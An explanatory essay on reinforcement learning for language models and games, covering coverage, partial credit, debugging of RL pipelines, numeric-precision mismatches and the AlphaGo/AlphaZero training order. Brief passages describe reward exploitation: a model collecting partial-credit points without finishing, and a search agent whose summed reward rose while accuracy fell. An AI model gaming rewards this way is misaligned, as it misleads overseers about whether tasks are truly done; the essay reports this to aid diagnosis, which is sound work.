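When coverage is poor, the model must generate more answers, but not necessarily have more of them scored. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm generates many answers and submits only the informative ones for scoring, and the number it submits does not depend on coverage. This matters if people do the scoring. It helps less in RLVR, where generating answers takes most of the computing power and checking them automatically often takes little.

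The proof assumes a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. It also covers the worst case, in which there is no clue to where the hidden answer is, whereas in an ordinary programming task a half-correct program may well resemble a correct one. The theorem therefore shows that no method can fix poor coverage on every task, but not that ordinary tasks are as hard as the hardest ones. Under the theorem, coverage from a source other than pre-training would work just as well.

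Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Coverage Principle* why pre-training is such a good source of occasional correct answers. They look at the share of answers in the data to which the model gives less than 1/N of their true probability, because N attempts will probably miss those answers. They prove that next-token prediction reduces this share faster than it reduces the loss. The share can be small even when the loss is infinite. For example, if a model covers 99.9% of the data perfectly well but gives zero probability to an answer that makes up the other 0.1%, its average loss is infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite.

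The result assumes that the data contains good answers at a reasonable rate. In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that a model's fit to the data kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse, and that for large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than fit did. A smoothly falling pre-training loss is therefore not good evidence that a model is ready for RL, and measuring pass@k on the intended tasks is a more direct test.

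### Rare demonstrations in the training data

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied training data that contains some good demonstrations, but few. In their main task, parity, the model receives a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and must give their product. Short examples give the product immediately, while long examples show the numbers being multiplied one at a time, with each intermediate result written down. Neural networks learn the long method easily because each step is simple, but learning to give the product immediately is believed to require exponentially many examples.

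In one experiment, small transformers were trained from scratch on lists of 50 numbers, with 25% of the examples showing a long method of reaching the answer. Even after about ten million examples, a model that always chose the most likely token was right only half the time, no better than guessing. Sampling tokens instead raised its accuracy to 62.5%, because it used the long method in a quarter of its answers and got those right, and guessed in the rest.

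The model had learned a reliable method but rarely used it. Let q be the share of training examples with long answers. A long answer begins by copying the first number, and a short guess is that same token half the time. After that token, a well-fitted model continues with the long method with probability 2q/(1 + q), which exceeds one half only if q is greater than 1/3. At q = 0.25 the probability is 0.4, so the most likely choice is to stop after one token.

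RL changes the proportions. In the simplest algorithm that Tsilivis and colleagues studied, the model generates answers and then trains on the correct ones. All its long answers are correct but only half of its short ones are, so the odds of a long answer double in each round:

new q = 2q / (1 + q)

The share q rises from 0.25 to 0.4 after one round, which is enough to make the correct answer the most likely one. Reaching that point from a share of 1% takes six rounds. For a simplified linear model, the researchers prove that pre-training followed by RL learns parity in a practical number of steps unless long demonstrations are exponentially rare. In their transformer experiments, RL raised accuracy from chance to 100% within a small number of samples, but starting it too early could make the answers longer without making them correct.

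Parity is a weak test of whether RL needs a model that already succeeds, because guessing earns a reward half the time. The same paper's multiplication experiments are a stronger test, because a blind guess at the product of two five-digit numbers is right about once in 10^10 attempts. After pre-training on data in which a minority of examples showed the working, the model's most likely answer was almost always wrong. RL then raised its accuracy to nearly 100%, but only from checkpoints that had begun to learn the method. In such runs, sampled answers were correct before RL about as often as the working appeared in the data. For seven-digit numbers with the working in only 10% of examples, pre-training did not teach the method in any of three runs, so RL had no emerging skill to reinforce.

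Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on grade-school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included the full reasoning. With SFT, accuracy levelled off below what the model reached when every example included reasoning. GRPO quickly reached that higher accuracy, even when started from the checkpoint after the first pass through the data, and then exceeded it. By then the model's solutions no longer resembled the SFT examples, so its pre-training probably contributed too.

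These results depend on favourable conditions, with correct demonstrations and the same task in both training stages. On lists of only 11 or 12 numbers, the model eventually learns parity from next-token prediction alone, so RL saves effort there but is not necessary. The paper also treats SFT as part of next-token training, so it supports some imitation before RL but does not show that a separate SFT stage is necessary.

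### Partial credit and easier tasks

A weak model may never complete a task and still get further on some attempts than on others. In the earlier 50-step task, the model has a 0.9 chance of success at each step. If the reward counts the steps completed before the first mistake, the average score is about 9, and the eight rollouts in a group almost never all get the same score. If the same groups of rollouts were rewarded only for completing the task, about 96% of the groups would provide no gradient.

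In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) calculate how much this can help. With a reward only for the final answer, the number of scored attempts needed is roughly inversely proportional to the starting model's chance of success. If that model does no better than guessing, an answer of N tokens with k choices at each position can take around k^N attempts, compared with around N × k if every token is checked. For 20 tokens with ten choices each, this means 10^20 attempts rather than 200, leaving out factors common to both. In their experiments, success rates on problems the model almost never solved at first stayed near zero when only the final answer earned a reward, but rose when each token did. As in the work of Foster and colleagues, the proofs cover a simplified model in which only the final layer learns, and they assume that each prompt has exactly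 one correct answer.

A grader that can check every token against the only correct answer must, in effect, already have that answer, so it would be simpler to show it to the model. Supervised training provides the right token at once, while RL has to find it by trying up to k possibilities. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu observe that if the learner keeps guessing until it finds the right answer, their policy gradient becomes the same as supervised training. So for ordinary text, perfect partial credit is a roundabout form of pre-training. Partial credit is more useful where a program can measure progress without having the solution, for instance by counting how many unit tests a piece of code passes. Even then, it creates a new exploit, since a model can collect points for the early steps and never finish.

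Training can also start with easier tasks. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.9 completes a five-step task 59% of the time, which is close to ideal for GRPO. If practice on short tasks raises its reliability to 0.98 per step, it will complete the 50-step task 36% of the time. Jang trained a Go network on a 9×9 board before moving it to the full 19×19 board, and reported that this greatly reduced the time needed to get started. The method depends on the easy task using the same skills as the hard one. Go uses the same skills on small and large boards, but it is less obvious what short task would prepare an untrained network to write a legal contract.

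A developer who already has the solution to a hard problem can make the problem easier by giving the model the beginning of that solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) used this method on difficult reasoning problems. Ordinary GRPO failed to solve about 65% of them in 16 attempts. The method adjusts how much of the reference solution the model receives until its success rate reaches a chosen target. Many problems that had provided no gradient then became usable. But the model was already pre-trained, and someone had to provide the reference solutions, so the method relies on fixed data as well as reward.

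In games, search can find better moves for a weak network to learn from. Search, partial credit and easier tasks can all take a model from almost no success to some success without imitating anyone. Pre-training is more general, because learning to predict existing text raises success rates on a very wide range of problems at once, while partial credit and graded sequences of tasks have to be designed separately for each kind of problem.

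Whether a model succeeds often enough for RL also depends on the task. A half-trained model might solve half of a set of arithmetic problems and none of a set of programming problems. It would then be ready for RL on the arithmetic, so a developer need not finish pre-training first. Even a fully pre-trained model may not be ready for some tasks. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* points out that web text contains few examples of an agent working through a long task. Developers therefore add a stage called mid-training, in which the model does more next-token prediction on data that resembles the intended tasks, until it succeeds often enough for RL to begin.

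## Finding the faulty component

When a supervised training run goes wrong, the most likely causes are the data, the model and the optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights), and engineers can test them one at a time. To test the optimizer, they train the same model twice on the same text in the same order, change only the optimizer, and compare the loss on text that neither run has seen. Apart from small random effects, any difference comes from the optimizer.

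The same test is much less informative in RL because, after one update, the two models no longer train on the same data. By step 500, a gap in reward reflects both the optimizer and the different text each model has generated and trained on.

RL also has more components that could be at fault. Suppose the average reward on a set of math problems stays at 10%. The grader may be rejecting right answers in an unexpected format. The environment, meaning whatever the model interacts with during a rollout, may be cutting answers off before they finish. The program that samples the rollouts may still have an old copy of the weights. The update rule may have a wrong sign. Or the model may be unable to solve more than a tenth of the problems. All five faults can produce the same flat reward curve, and each changes what the other parts receive.

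### Seeds, codebases and small details

RL researchers met this problem in simulated robotics, where small networks learn to run or hop from scratch. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test of the difference gave p = 0.0016. A single split doesn't show how often this happens, but some papers of the time averaged fewer than five runs, so an algorithm may have appeared better just by chance.

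That test used TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update. Three published implementations, given the same settings, reached average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah.

Some faults appeared only when two working components were combined. When Henderson and colleagues gave PPO a larger policy network, its score on a hopping task fell from 2,790 to 61, but the same change raised TRPO's score from 2,674 to 2,980. The larger network changed about 34 times as much at each update, measured by KL divergence, so PPO probably needed different settings. Testing the larger network with TRPO would not have revealed the problem.

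*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) investigated why PPO outperforms TRPO, its predecessor. The usual explanation was clipping, but the standard PPO code also contained nine details, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate, that the original description mentioned briefly or not at all. The researchers trained both algorithms with and without these details, using at least 80 runs for each figure.

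| Average score | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The implementation details raised the score in all six comparisons, while switching from TRPO to PPO raised it in only four, and by less. When Engstrom and colleagues removed clipping from PPO and tuned the details, the score hardly changed on two tasks and fell by about 13% on the third. People had wrongly credited clipping with much of PPO's success, and they could as easily have blamed the wrong component for a failure.

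*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later study that lists 37 details needed to reproduce PPO's results on Atari games. The survey also gives an example in which the environment and the update rule each work correctly, but the end of an episode means something different in each. A simulated robot's episode can end because the robot falls over or because time runs out. More reward would have been available after the time limit, but not after a fall. Code that treats both endings as falls loses 20 to 40% of its performance on standard tasks.

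All these experiments used small networks trained from scratch, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a language model's results would vary. However, researchers also used PPO on language models, where they faced the same difficulty in assigning credit and blame to individual components.

### A sign error overnight

An early RLHF project at OpenAI had a much plainer fault. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training a model to continue stories in a positive tone when a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. Normally that would have produced gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect was that the model still stayed close to natural language. In effect, the policy was maximizing

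−reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

Raters were instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. Because training now rewarded low ratings, the policy soon produced only such text, even for innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem when training had finished.

Nearly everything in this run worked. The raters followed their instructions, the penalty kept the text fluent, and the optimizer optimized the objective it was given. Testing the reward model alone would probably not have revealed the error, because it occurred after the reward was computed and before the model was updated.

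The same project's online system collected ratings, trained the reward model and trained the policy all at once, so a bug in any one of these tasks broke the whole run. The researchers often had to switch to an offline version to debug one part, such as reward model training, and then switch back. For future work, they planned to collect a batch of ratings, train the reward model, freeze it, train the policy against it, and repeat. This is close to the procedure that became standard. Debugging therefore influenced the order of stages within RLHF, but this is not evidence about pre-training, which had already finished.

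### Opening the loop

The general remedy is to open the loop. Engineers run each part on inputs that the other parts cannot change, then reconnect the parts one at a time. A sensible order is:

1. Freeze the data. Save some prompts, rollouts and rewards to a file and train from the file. Repeated runs should now give nearly the same result, so when the result changes, the latest change to the code is the likely cause. Verma recommends several other cheap checks before a run, including converting an example to tokens and back, saving and reloading a small checkpoint, and verifying which tokens the loss covers. For an agent that uses a search engine, the loss must cover the model's queries and exclude the search results, which the model did not write.

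2. Overfit a small batch. Train on eight answers until the model reproduces them almost perfectly. A model with billions of weights can easily memorize eight answers, so if the loss won't approach zero, the model, the optimizer or the loss calculation has a fault. Then take one RL step on the same answers and check that those with above-average rewards have become more likely. This should expose a flipped sign like OpenAI's. One step is enough, and many would do harm, because RL on frozen data goes on pushing down the probability of a below-average answer without limit.

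3. Test the grader on known answers. The set should include right answers in odd formats, wrong answers that look right, unfinished answers and blank ones. Passing is no guarantee for later, since Egashira and colleagues found that a grader can become less accurate as the policy changes, so the test needs fresh rollouts from time to time.

4. Compare the sampler with the trainer. Give the same weights and the same text to the program that writes rollouts and the program that computes updates, and check that they assign nearly the same probability to every token. Then update the trainer's weights, copy them across, and confirm that the sampler's output changes too.

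5. Close the loop on problems within the model's reach. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, built a test for this purpose. They gave a small reasoning model 40 attempts at each problem in a mathematics collection and kept the 1,460 problems that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should bring accuracy on these close to 100%, and they suggest 95% as a pass mark. If training stalls well below that, a lack of ability in the model is an unlikely explanation.

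Each step adds one new part to others that have already passed, so a new failure most likely comes from the new part or its connection to the rest. The first three steps also take little compute because they need few or no new rollouts.

### Two programs with the same weights

The comparison in step 4 checks for a fault particular to language models. Developers use separate programs to write long answers quickly and to compute gradients, such as vLLM for sampling and Megatron for training. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights, because they calculate them in different ways and in a different order. The rollouts are therefore slightly off-policy, even though the model being trained has just written them.

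The order in which a program adds numbers matters because computers round the results. BF16, the 16-bit format most developers use for training, has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.003 to 1, the result rounds to 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, 1 + 0.006 rounds up to 1.0078. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) points out that two programs can still get different results when both store numbers in BF16, because one may round between two operations while the other keeps the extra digits.

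FP16, an older 16-bit format, is eight times as precise. The example gives about 1.0059 in FP16, whichever addition comes first. But FP16 covers a much smaller range, so very large values overflow and very small gradients round to zero.

Small errors add up over a long answer. Suppose the two programs' probabilities for each token differ by about 1%, in random directions. Over 10,000 tokens, their probabilities for the whole answer will typically differ by a factor of about 2.7. If the errors all went in the same direction, the factor would be about e^100.

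Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch between training and inference, measured over whole answers, was roughly 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. On their 1,460 problems, ordinary GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% accuracy in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. With FP16 for both training and inference, accuracy reached about 99%.

Switching everything to FP16 changes the training calculations as well as the mismatch, so it doesn't isolate the cause. A better test kept training in BF16 and raised only the sampler's precision, to 32-bit FP32. That run also remained stable, which points to the disagreement between the sampling and training programs as the cause. But sampling took nearly three times as long, so this isn't a practical solution. In the runs that collapsed, the disagreement grew beforehand until one program sometimes gave a token a probability near 1 while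 the other gave it a probability near 0. Monitoring the disagreement may therefore give a team some warning of a collapse.

*FP8-RL* (2026) mentions other remedies, such as reweighting the updates to allow for the mismatch and engineering the two programs until their results agree to the last bit. According to Qi and colleagues, reweighting as people usually implement it adds about 25% to the computation needed for training. It also still improves the model as the trainer computes it, although users get the model as the sampler computes it.

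### Stale rollouts and changing experts

A rollout can also be off-policy because it is stale, meaning the model has changed since generating it. Sampling a batch takes as long as generating its longest answer, and extra processors don't shorten that time, so teams often get more use from each batch by dividing it into several smaller ones and updating the model after each. With eight small batches, the model has already changed seven times by the time it trains on the last one.

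Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, treat mismatch and staleness together. The authors belong to the Qwen team at Alibaba. For each token, they compare the trainer's current probability with the sampler's probability when it wrote the token:

current trainer / old sampler = (old trainer / old sampler) × (current trainer / old trainer)

The first factor on the right measures the mismatch between the programs, and the second measures staleness. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.50, the trainer gives it 0.40 with the same weights, and the updated trainer gives it 0.44, the ratio is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. Multiplying the token's contribution to the update by this ratio is a form of importance sampling, a standard way to learn from data that a different policy produced.

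Zheng and colleagues show that correcting each token separately gives approximately the right gradient for the whole answer, as long as the ratios stay close to 1. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that such corrections adjust for the choice of each token but don't account for how likely the text before it was.

Mixture-of-experts models make large ratios more common. These models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. If two experts score 0.501 and 0.499, a rounding error can reverse their order, and the token then passes through different weights. A small update to the model can have the same effect. Routing Replay prevents this by recording an earlier choice of experts and reusing it during the update. The drawback is that the policy being trained then differs from the one that would choose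 its own experts.

The Qwen team tested these ideas on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that had already gone through SFT. The training set contained 4,096 mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward, and each update used 1,024 answers. To make the mismatch large, the team sampled in FP8, an 8-bit format, and trained in BF16.

In the on-policy runs, each batch was used for only one update, so no rollout was stale. A basic policy gradient with the importance-sampling correction was the most stable method and scored highest. Without the correction, training soon collapsed and entropy dropped sharply. An engineer who saw only the entropy curve might have mistaken this for ordinary RL entropy collapse and added an entropy bonus, which would have left the mismatch uncorrected.

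With two or more updates per batch, the correction was no longer enough. Training needed both clipping and Routing Replay, and it collapsed early if either was missing. The best version of Routing Replay depended on how stale the data was. Repeating the trainer's earlier choice of experts worked better with two updates per batch, and repeating the sampler's choice worked better with four or eight. In the on-policy runs, repeating the sampler's choices brought no improvement. An earlier study had reported a benefit in on-policy training, but it sampled in BF16 and ran for at most 180 steps. Whether Routing Replay helps therefore depends on the settings of several other components.

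Few teams have enough computing power to isolate faults this way. Each update took five to six GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour), so a run of 1,000 updates would take 5,000 to 6,000, and the whole study used hundreds of thousands. The stability results also come from one model and one kind of task, so the best settings may differ for other models and tasks.

### Three failures on a small budget

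Verma's casebook of failed runs describes diagnosis with much less computing power. It is one practitioner's small-scale work, so its figures are useful as examples but not as estimates of how common each fault is.

Verma made four attempts to train a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with low-precision sampling. All four failed before training began, though Verma at first recorded the result as a collapse caused by noise in the router. The software had to split each expert, 768 units wide, across several processors, and its FP8 method needed pieces whose width was a multiple of 128. Splitting by eight or four gave widths of 96 or 192, which did not meet this requirement. Splitting by two gave 384, which did, but the processors ran out of memory. The remaining attempt used other number formats, which the software did not support. Zheng and colleagues did train a model of this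 size with FP8 sampling, so the obstacle was Verma's particular software and hardware.

Another case is the search agent whose reward rose while its accuracy fell. Its reward summed five components, including whether the answer was correct, how well the retrieved text supported the answer, and penalties for wasteful searching. By step 1,000 the reward was about 0.50, while accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. At step 1,302 the answers grew too long and the run collapsed. Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

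That made the reward the most likely cause, because it gave credit for good searching habits even when the answer was wrong. Verma changed it to give that credit only in proportion to correctness, and reports that the exploitation stopped. In a later comparison, however, a run that used the original kind of summed reward did not collapse, though its results were worse, so the reward was probably not the only cause of the earlier collapse.

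The third failure came from a recommended setting that excludes unfinished answers from training. This is reasonable when few answers reach the length limit. In Verma's run a large share did, so the setting discarded most of the batch and left too few answers in each group to compare. Learning stalled, and the cause wasn't visible in the loss. Raising the length limit solved the problem.

### What tests on fixed data miss

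These cases support the premise that faults are hard to isolate once the loop is running. They give less support to the idea that a team can prevent such faults by perfecting the earlier stages. BF16 is the clearest counterexample. It became the standard format because its wide range makes pre-training more stable, and developers used it for RL because it had worked in pre-training. Qi and colleagues found that a model solved about as many problems in BF16 as in FP16 or FP32 before RL began, so neither pre-training nor an ordinary benchmark revealed the problem.

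SFT can be misleading in a similar way, since it never tests the model on text the model generated. Verma warns that token-by-token accuracy during SFT can look excellent while the model's complete answers are poor. On a task of counting objects in pictures, RL raised the accuracy of complete answers from about 78% to 100% in 127 steps, and the SFT loss could not have shown that this much improvement was possible.

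Separating the parts can also change the result. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a fixed set of ratings worked as well as continually updated ones for story continuations. For summaries, raters preferred the model trained on updated ratings about 65% of the time. The researchers warned that individual runs varied considerably, so part of this difference may be due to chance.

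Pre-training makes diagnosis easier in one important respect. If an untrained network scores 0 on every rollout, the grader may be broken or the network may be unable to solve any of the problems, and the rewards are the same either way. Qi and colleagues removed unsolvable problems from their test for much the same reason. A model known to solve some of the problems removes this ambiguity, which is a good reason to develop an RL system with a pre-trained model.

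The case for perfecting SFT first is weaker. Zheng and colleagues trained three versions of a smaller mixture-of-experts model, each on SFT data from a different teacher model, and all three reached similar accuracy after long, stable RL. This suggests that differences between good SFT datasets matter less than a stable RL loop. It does not show that SFT is unnecessary, because every version had learned from a strong teacher.

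A team can also debug its RL system on a small existing model while it is still pre-training the large one it intends to release. It will then need to repeat some of the checks on the large model, because routing faults cannot occur in a small model without mixture-of-experts layers, and a rounding error that builds up over thousands of tokens may not show up in short answers.

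## What AlphaGo and AlphaZero show about the order

AlphaGo learned from human games first and self-play second, so it looks like a precedent for the order of training in language models. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used no human games and look like counterexamples. How much their example applies to language models depends on what replaced the human games.

### AlphaGo in 2016

In Go, two players place stones on a 19×19 board and try to control the most territory. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo used neural networks to reduce the search. A policy network proposes promising moves, and a value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search doesn't have to play every line to the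 end. DeepMind trained these networks in three main stages.

| Stage | Data | Time on 50 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network, supervised | 28 million positions from human games | about three weeks |
| Policy network, RL | 1.28 million games of self-play | one day |
| Value network, supervised | 30 million positions from self-play | one week |

After the supervised stage, the policy network predicted the human expert's move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. Silver and colleagues say they began with supervised learning because it provides "fast, efficient learning updates with immediate feedback and high-quality gradients". This is a claim about efficiency, and it does not rule out that self-play could have worked from the start.

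In the RL stage, the policy network started with its supervised weights and played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Varying the opponents kept it from overfitting to its current style, an early precaution against the feedback loop. Training made every move in a won game more likely and every move in a lost game less likely. After a day, the network beat its supervised version in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, compared with 11% for an earlier network trained only on human games.

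The value network was harder to train. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, and it memorized them. Successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same final result, so the network could match a position to a game it had trained on and output that game's result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The dataset held only 160,000 human games, so taking one position from each would have left very little data. DeepMind instead had the RL policy play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions. AlphaGo's last training stage was therefore supervised learning on data generated by the RL policy, because the human games were inadequate.

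The supervised policy also worked better inside the search than the RL policy, even though the RL policy beat it head to head. The researchers attribute this to people considering a varied set of good moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. This resembles the loss of variety that RL causes in language models. But a value network trained on the RL policy's games worked better than one trained on the supervised policy's games. So in the finished program, the network that proposed moves had learned only from people, and RL contributed through the value network.

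Testing a component by itself could mislead in other ways too. DeepMind tried a larger policy network that averaged its predictions over the eight rotations and reflections of the board. Without search, it won 69% of its games against the policy network used in AlphaGo's matches. Inside AlphaGo, it won 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of about 5 and the search could examine far fewer positions.

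AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

### Without human games

Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that DeepMind wanted to do without human knowledge because, for some problems, it is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the program, AlphaGo Zero, which began with random weights and random moves. Over three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 search simulations for each move. At about 150 moves a game, that is more than a trillion simulations.

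AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after 72. Earlier research had suggested that self-play would make a network's strength oscillate or make it suddenly forget what it had learned, but Silver and colleagues report that progress was smooth throughout.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It started out stronger than the self-taught player and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. This compares self-play with imitation alone, whereas language models are trained by imitation and then RL. The closest equivalent to that order is AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. Master beat leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days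 on 29 million games, then beat Master 89–11. The match shows that the human games were unnecessary, but it doesn't isolate their effect or show that they did harm, because Master also used some handcrafted features that AlphaGo Zero lacked.

AlphaZero applied almost the same method to three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that, for each game, AlphaZero started from random weights and surpassed a champion program within hours.

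| Game | Program surpassed | Training time | Result of a later 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero's short training times understate how much computation it needed. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network, so the four hours of chess training took about 20,000 chip-hours of self-play. Nearly all the hardware was used to produce data, which a project with human games already has.

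"From scratch" also describes the final run better than the whole project. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules, a way to score finished games, and a network suited to a square grid. It tuned the search settings using networks from a preliminary run, then retuned them for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run.

### How search turns games into labels

AlphaGo Zero's policy network learned by imitating the results of its own search rather than human moves. The search usually chose stronger moves than the network alone. For each move in a game of self-play, training works as follows.

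1. The network looks at the position and gives each legal move a probability. It also estimates the final result, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

2. The search runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows the most promising moves through the positions examined so far until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates.

3. The search adds that evaluation to the running average for every move on the path that led there.

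4. After the last simulation, the program counts how often the search tried each move. It saves these shares as the label for the position and uses them to choose the move it plays.

5. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the program saves the result with every position from the game.

6. The network trains on the saved positions to predict both the search's shares and the winner.

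In step 2, the search picks the move with the highest total of

average result + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

where P is the network's probability for the move and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network likes or that the search has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1, there are three legal moves, and the search has run 16 simulations.

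| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average result | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The network gave C a low probability, but the one simulation that tried it went well, so the search tries it again. If the average results stayed the same for all 1,600 simulations, A would get about 59 visits, B 23 and C 1,518. The label for the position would be 0.04, 0.01 and 0.95.

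The loss for the moves is the cross-entropy used in pre-training, except that the label spreads its probability over several moves instead of putting it all on one token. The push on each move's logit is the label minus the network's current probability, which is −0.56 for A, −0.29 for B and +0.85 for C. The push falls to zero when the network's probabilities match the search's, so training on a batch of saved positions has a point where the updates stop, as training on a fixed dataset does. Each round is therefore an ordinary supervised problem, but there is still a feedback loop between rounds, because the improved network guides the next searches and so changes the next labels.

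A policy gradient provides much less guidance than search. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang gave the example of two equally good players whose match of 100 games ends 51–49 because one found a better move in a single game. If each game lasts 300 moves, the match contains 30,000 moves, and only one is worth learning from. Rewarding every move in every won game mostly reinforces what the players would have done anyway. Search gives every position its own label, even in a lost game.

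Self-play also avoids the problem of rare success, because one side wins every game of Go. Even if both sides move at random, the success rate is 50% from the first game. The value network first learns to judge late positions, which are easy because little can still change, and the search then uses those estimates to evaluate earlier positions. Jang estimated that about 50,000 random games on a small 9×9 board are enough to train a fairly good value network.

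Search doesn't always improve on the network. Jang described how it can fail if the programs resign every lost game early. The training data then contains few late positions, so the network becomes worse at evaluating them, and the search uses those poor evaluations when it evaluates earlier moves. Playing a tenth of the games to the end prevents this. AlphaGo Zero also played a tenth of its games to the end, though the stated purpose was to check that the program was not resigning games it could have won.

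AlphaGo Zero had another safeguard. A new version of the network could generate training games only after it had won more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time, so a bad update was unlikely to affect the data. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest network, and it still learned steadily, so the safeguard can't have been the main reason for the stability. Silver and colleagues attribute the stability to having search inside the training loop. That fits how the labels work, but they did not confirm it by training a version from random weights without search.

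### Comparing networks on frozen games

AlphaGo Zero differed from AlphaGo Lee in both its network design and how it learned. AlphaGo Lee had separate policy and value networks made of plain convolutional layers, which process the board in small overlapping patches. AlphaGo Zero combined the two in a single network built from residual blocks, which add their output to their input to make deep networks easier to train. Comparing the designs by running self-play with each would have taken a lot of compute, and the results would have been hard to interpret, as with any comparison made inside the self-play loop.

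DeepMind compared network designs outside the self-play loop. It trained four networks with the same loss on a fixed set of games that AlphaGo Zero had played after 72 hours of training. The designs used either plain or residual blocks, and either separated or combined the policy and value networks. DeepMind then had the four networks play each other using the same search. Residual blocks added over 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. A player with a 600-point advantage should win about 97% of its games.

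This is an example of settling a component on fixed data, and it also shows where the method can go wrong. Training the designs on the same fixed set of games made them comparable, but only actual play showed which was better. Combining the networks made move prediction slightly less accurate, so a team that judged the designs by accuracy alone would have kept the networks separate and lost about 600 Elo points.

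The comparison also used games from a completed run that already had the combined residual network, so it explains AlphaGo Zero's strength but did not guide its design. It doesn't show that the networks would have ranked the same on human games or on games from the first day of self-play, which a team would have to rely on when choosing a network before any large RL run.

### Rebuilding AlphaGo in 2026

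Jang's reconstruction of AlphaGo shows which order one experienced engineer chose when both routes were known to work. Jang had not played Go before and, according to the longer transcript published by Dwarkesh, spent part of the first week learning the rules, because someone who doesn't know them can't easily spot bugs in the code.

Jang recommends starting with games by strong human players or an existing program. A network trains to predict the moves and the winner, then plays its most likely move, with no search. According to Jang, a network of about ten layers and under three million parameters can beat most human players this way. If it can't, there is probably a fault in the rules, the data or the training code, and the engineer can look for it before adding search. Search comes next, once the value estimates are good, because searching with bad estimates wastes computation. Self-play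 from random weights comes last.

Jang's general rule is to start a research project as close to success as possible and improve it from there. Jang presents this as a way to find faults and save effort. The budget was small, with about $4,000 for exploratory work and $3,000 for the final run. The bot also learned by training against KataGo, a strong open-source Go program from 2020 that AlphaGo Zero's developers did not have. When the interview was recorded, Jang was still testing whether the system could learn from scratch. The rebuild is therefore good evidence that starting with expert data is convenient, but it provides little evidence on whether doing so is necessary.

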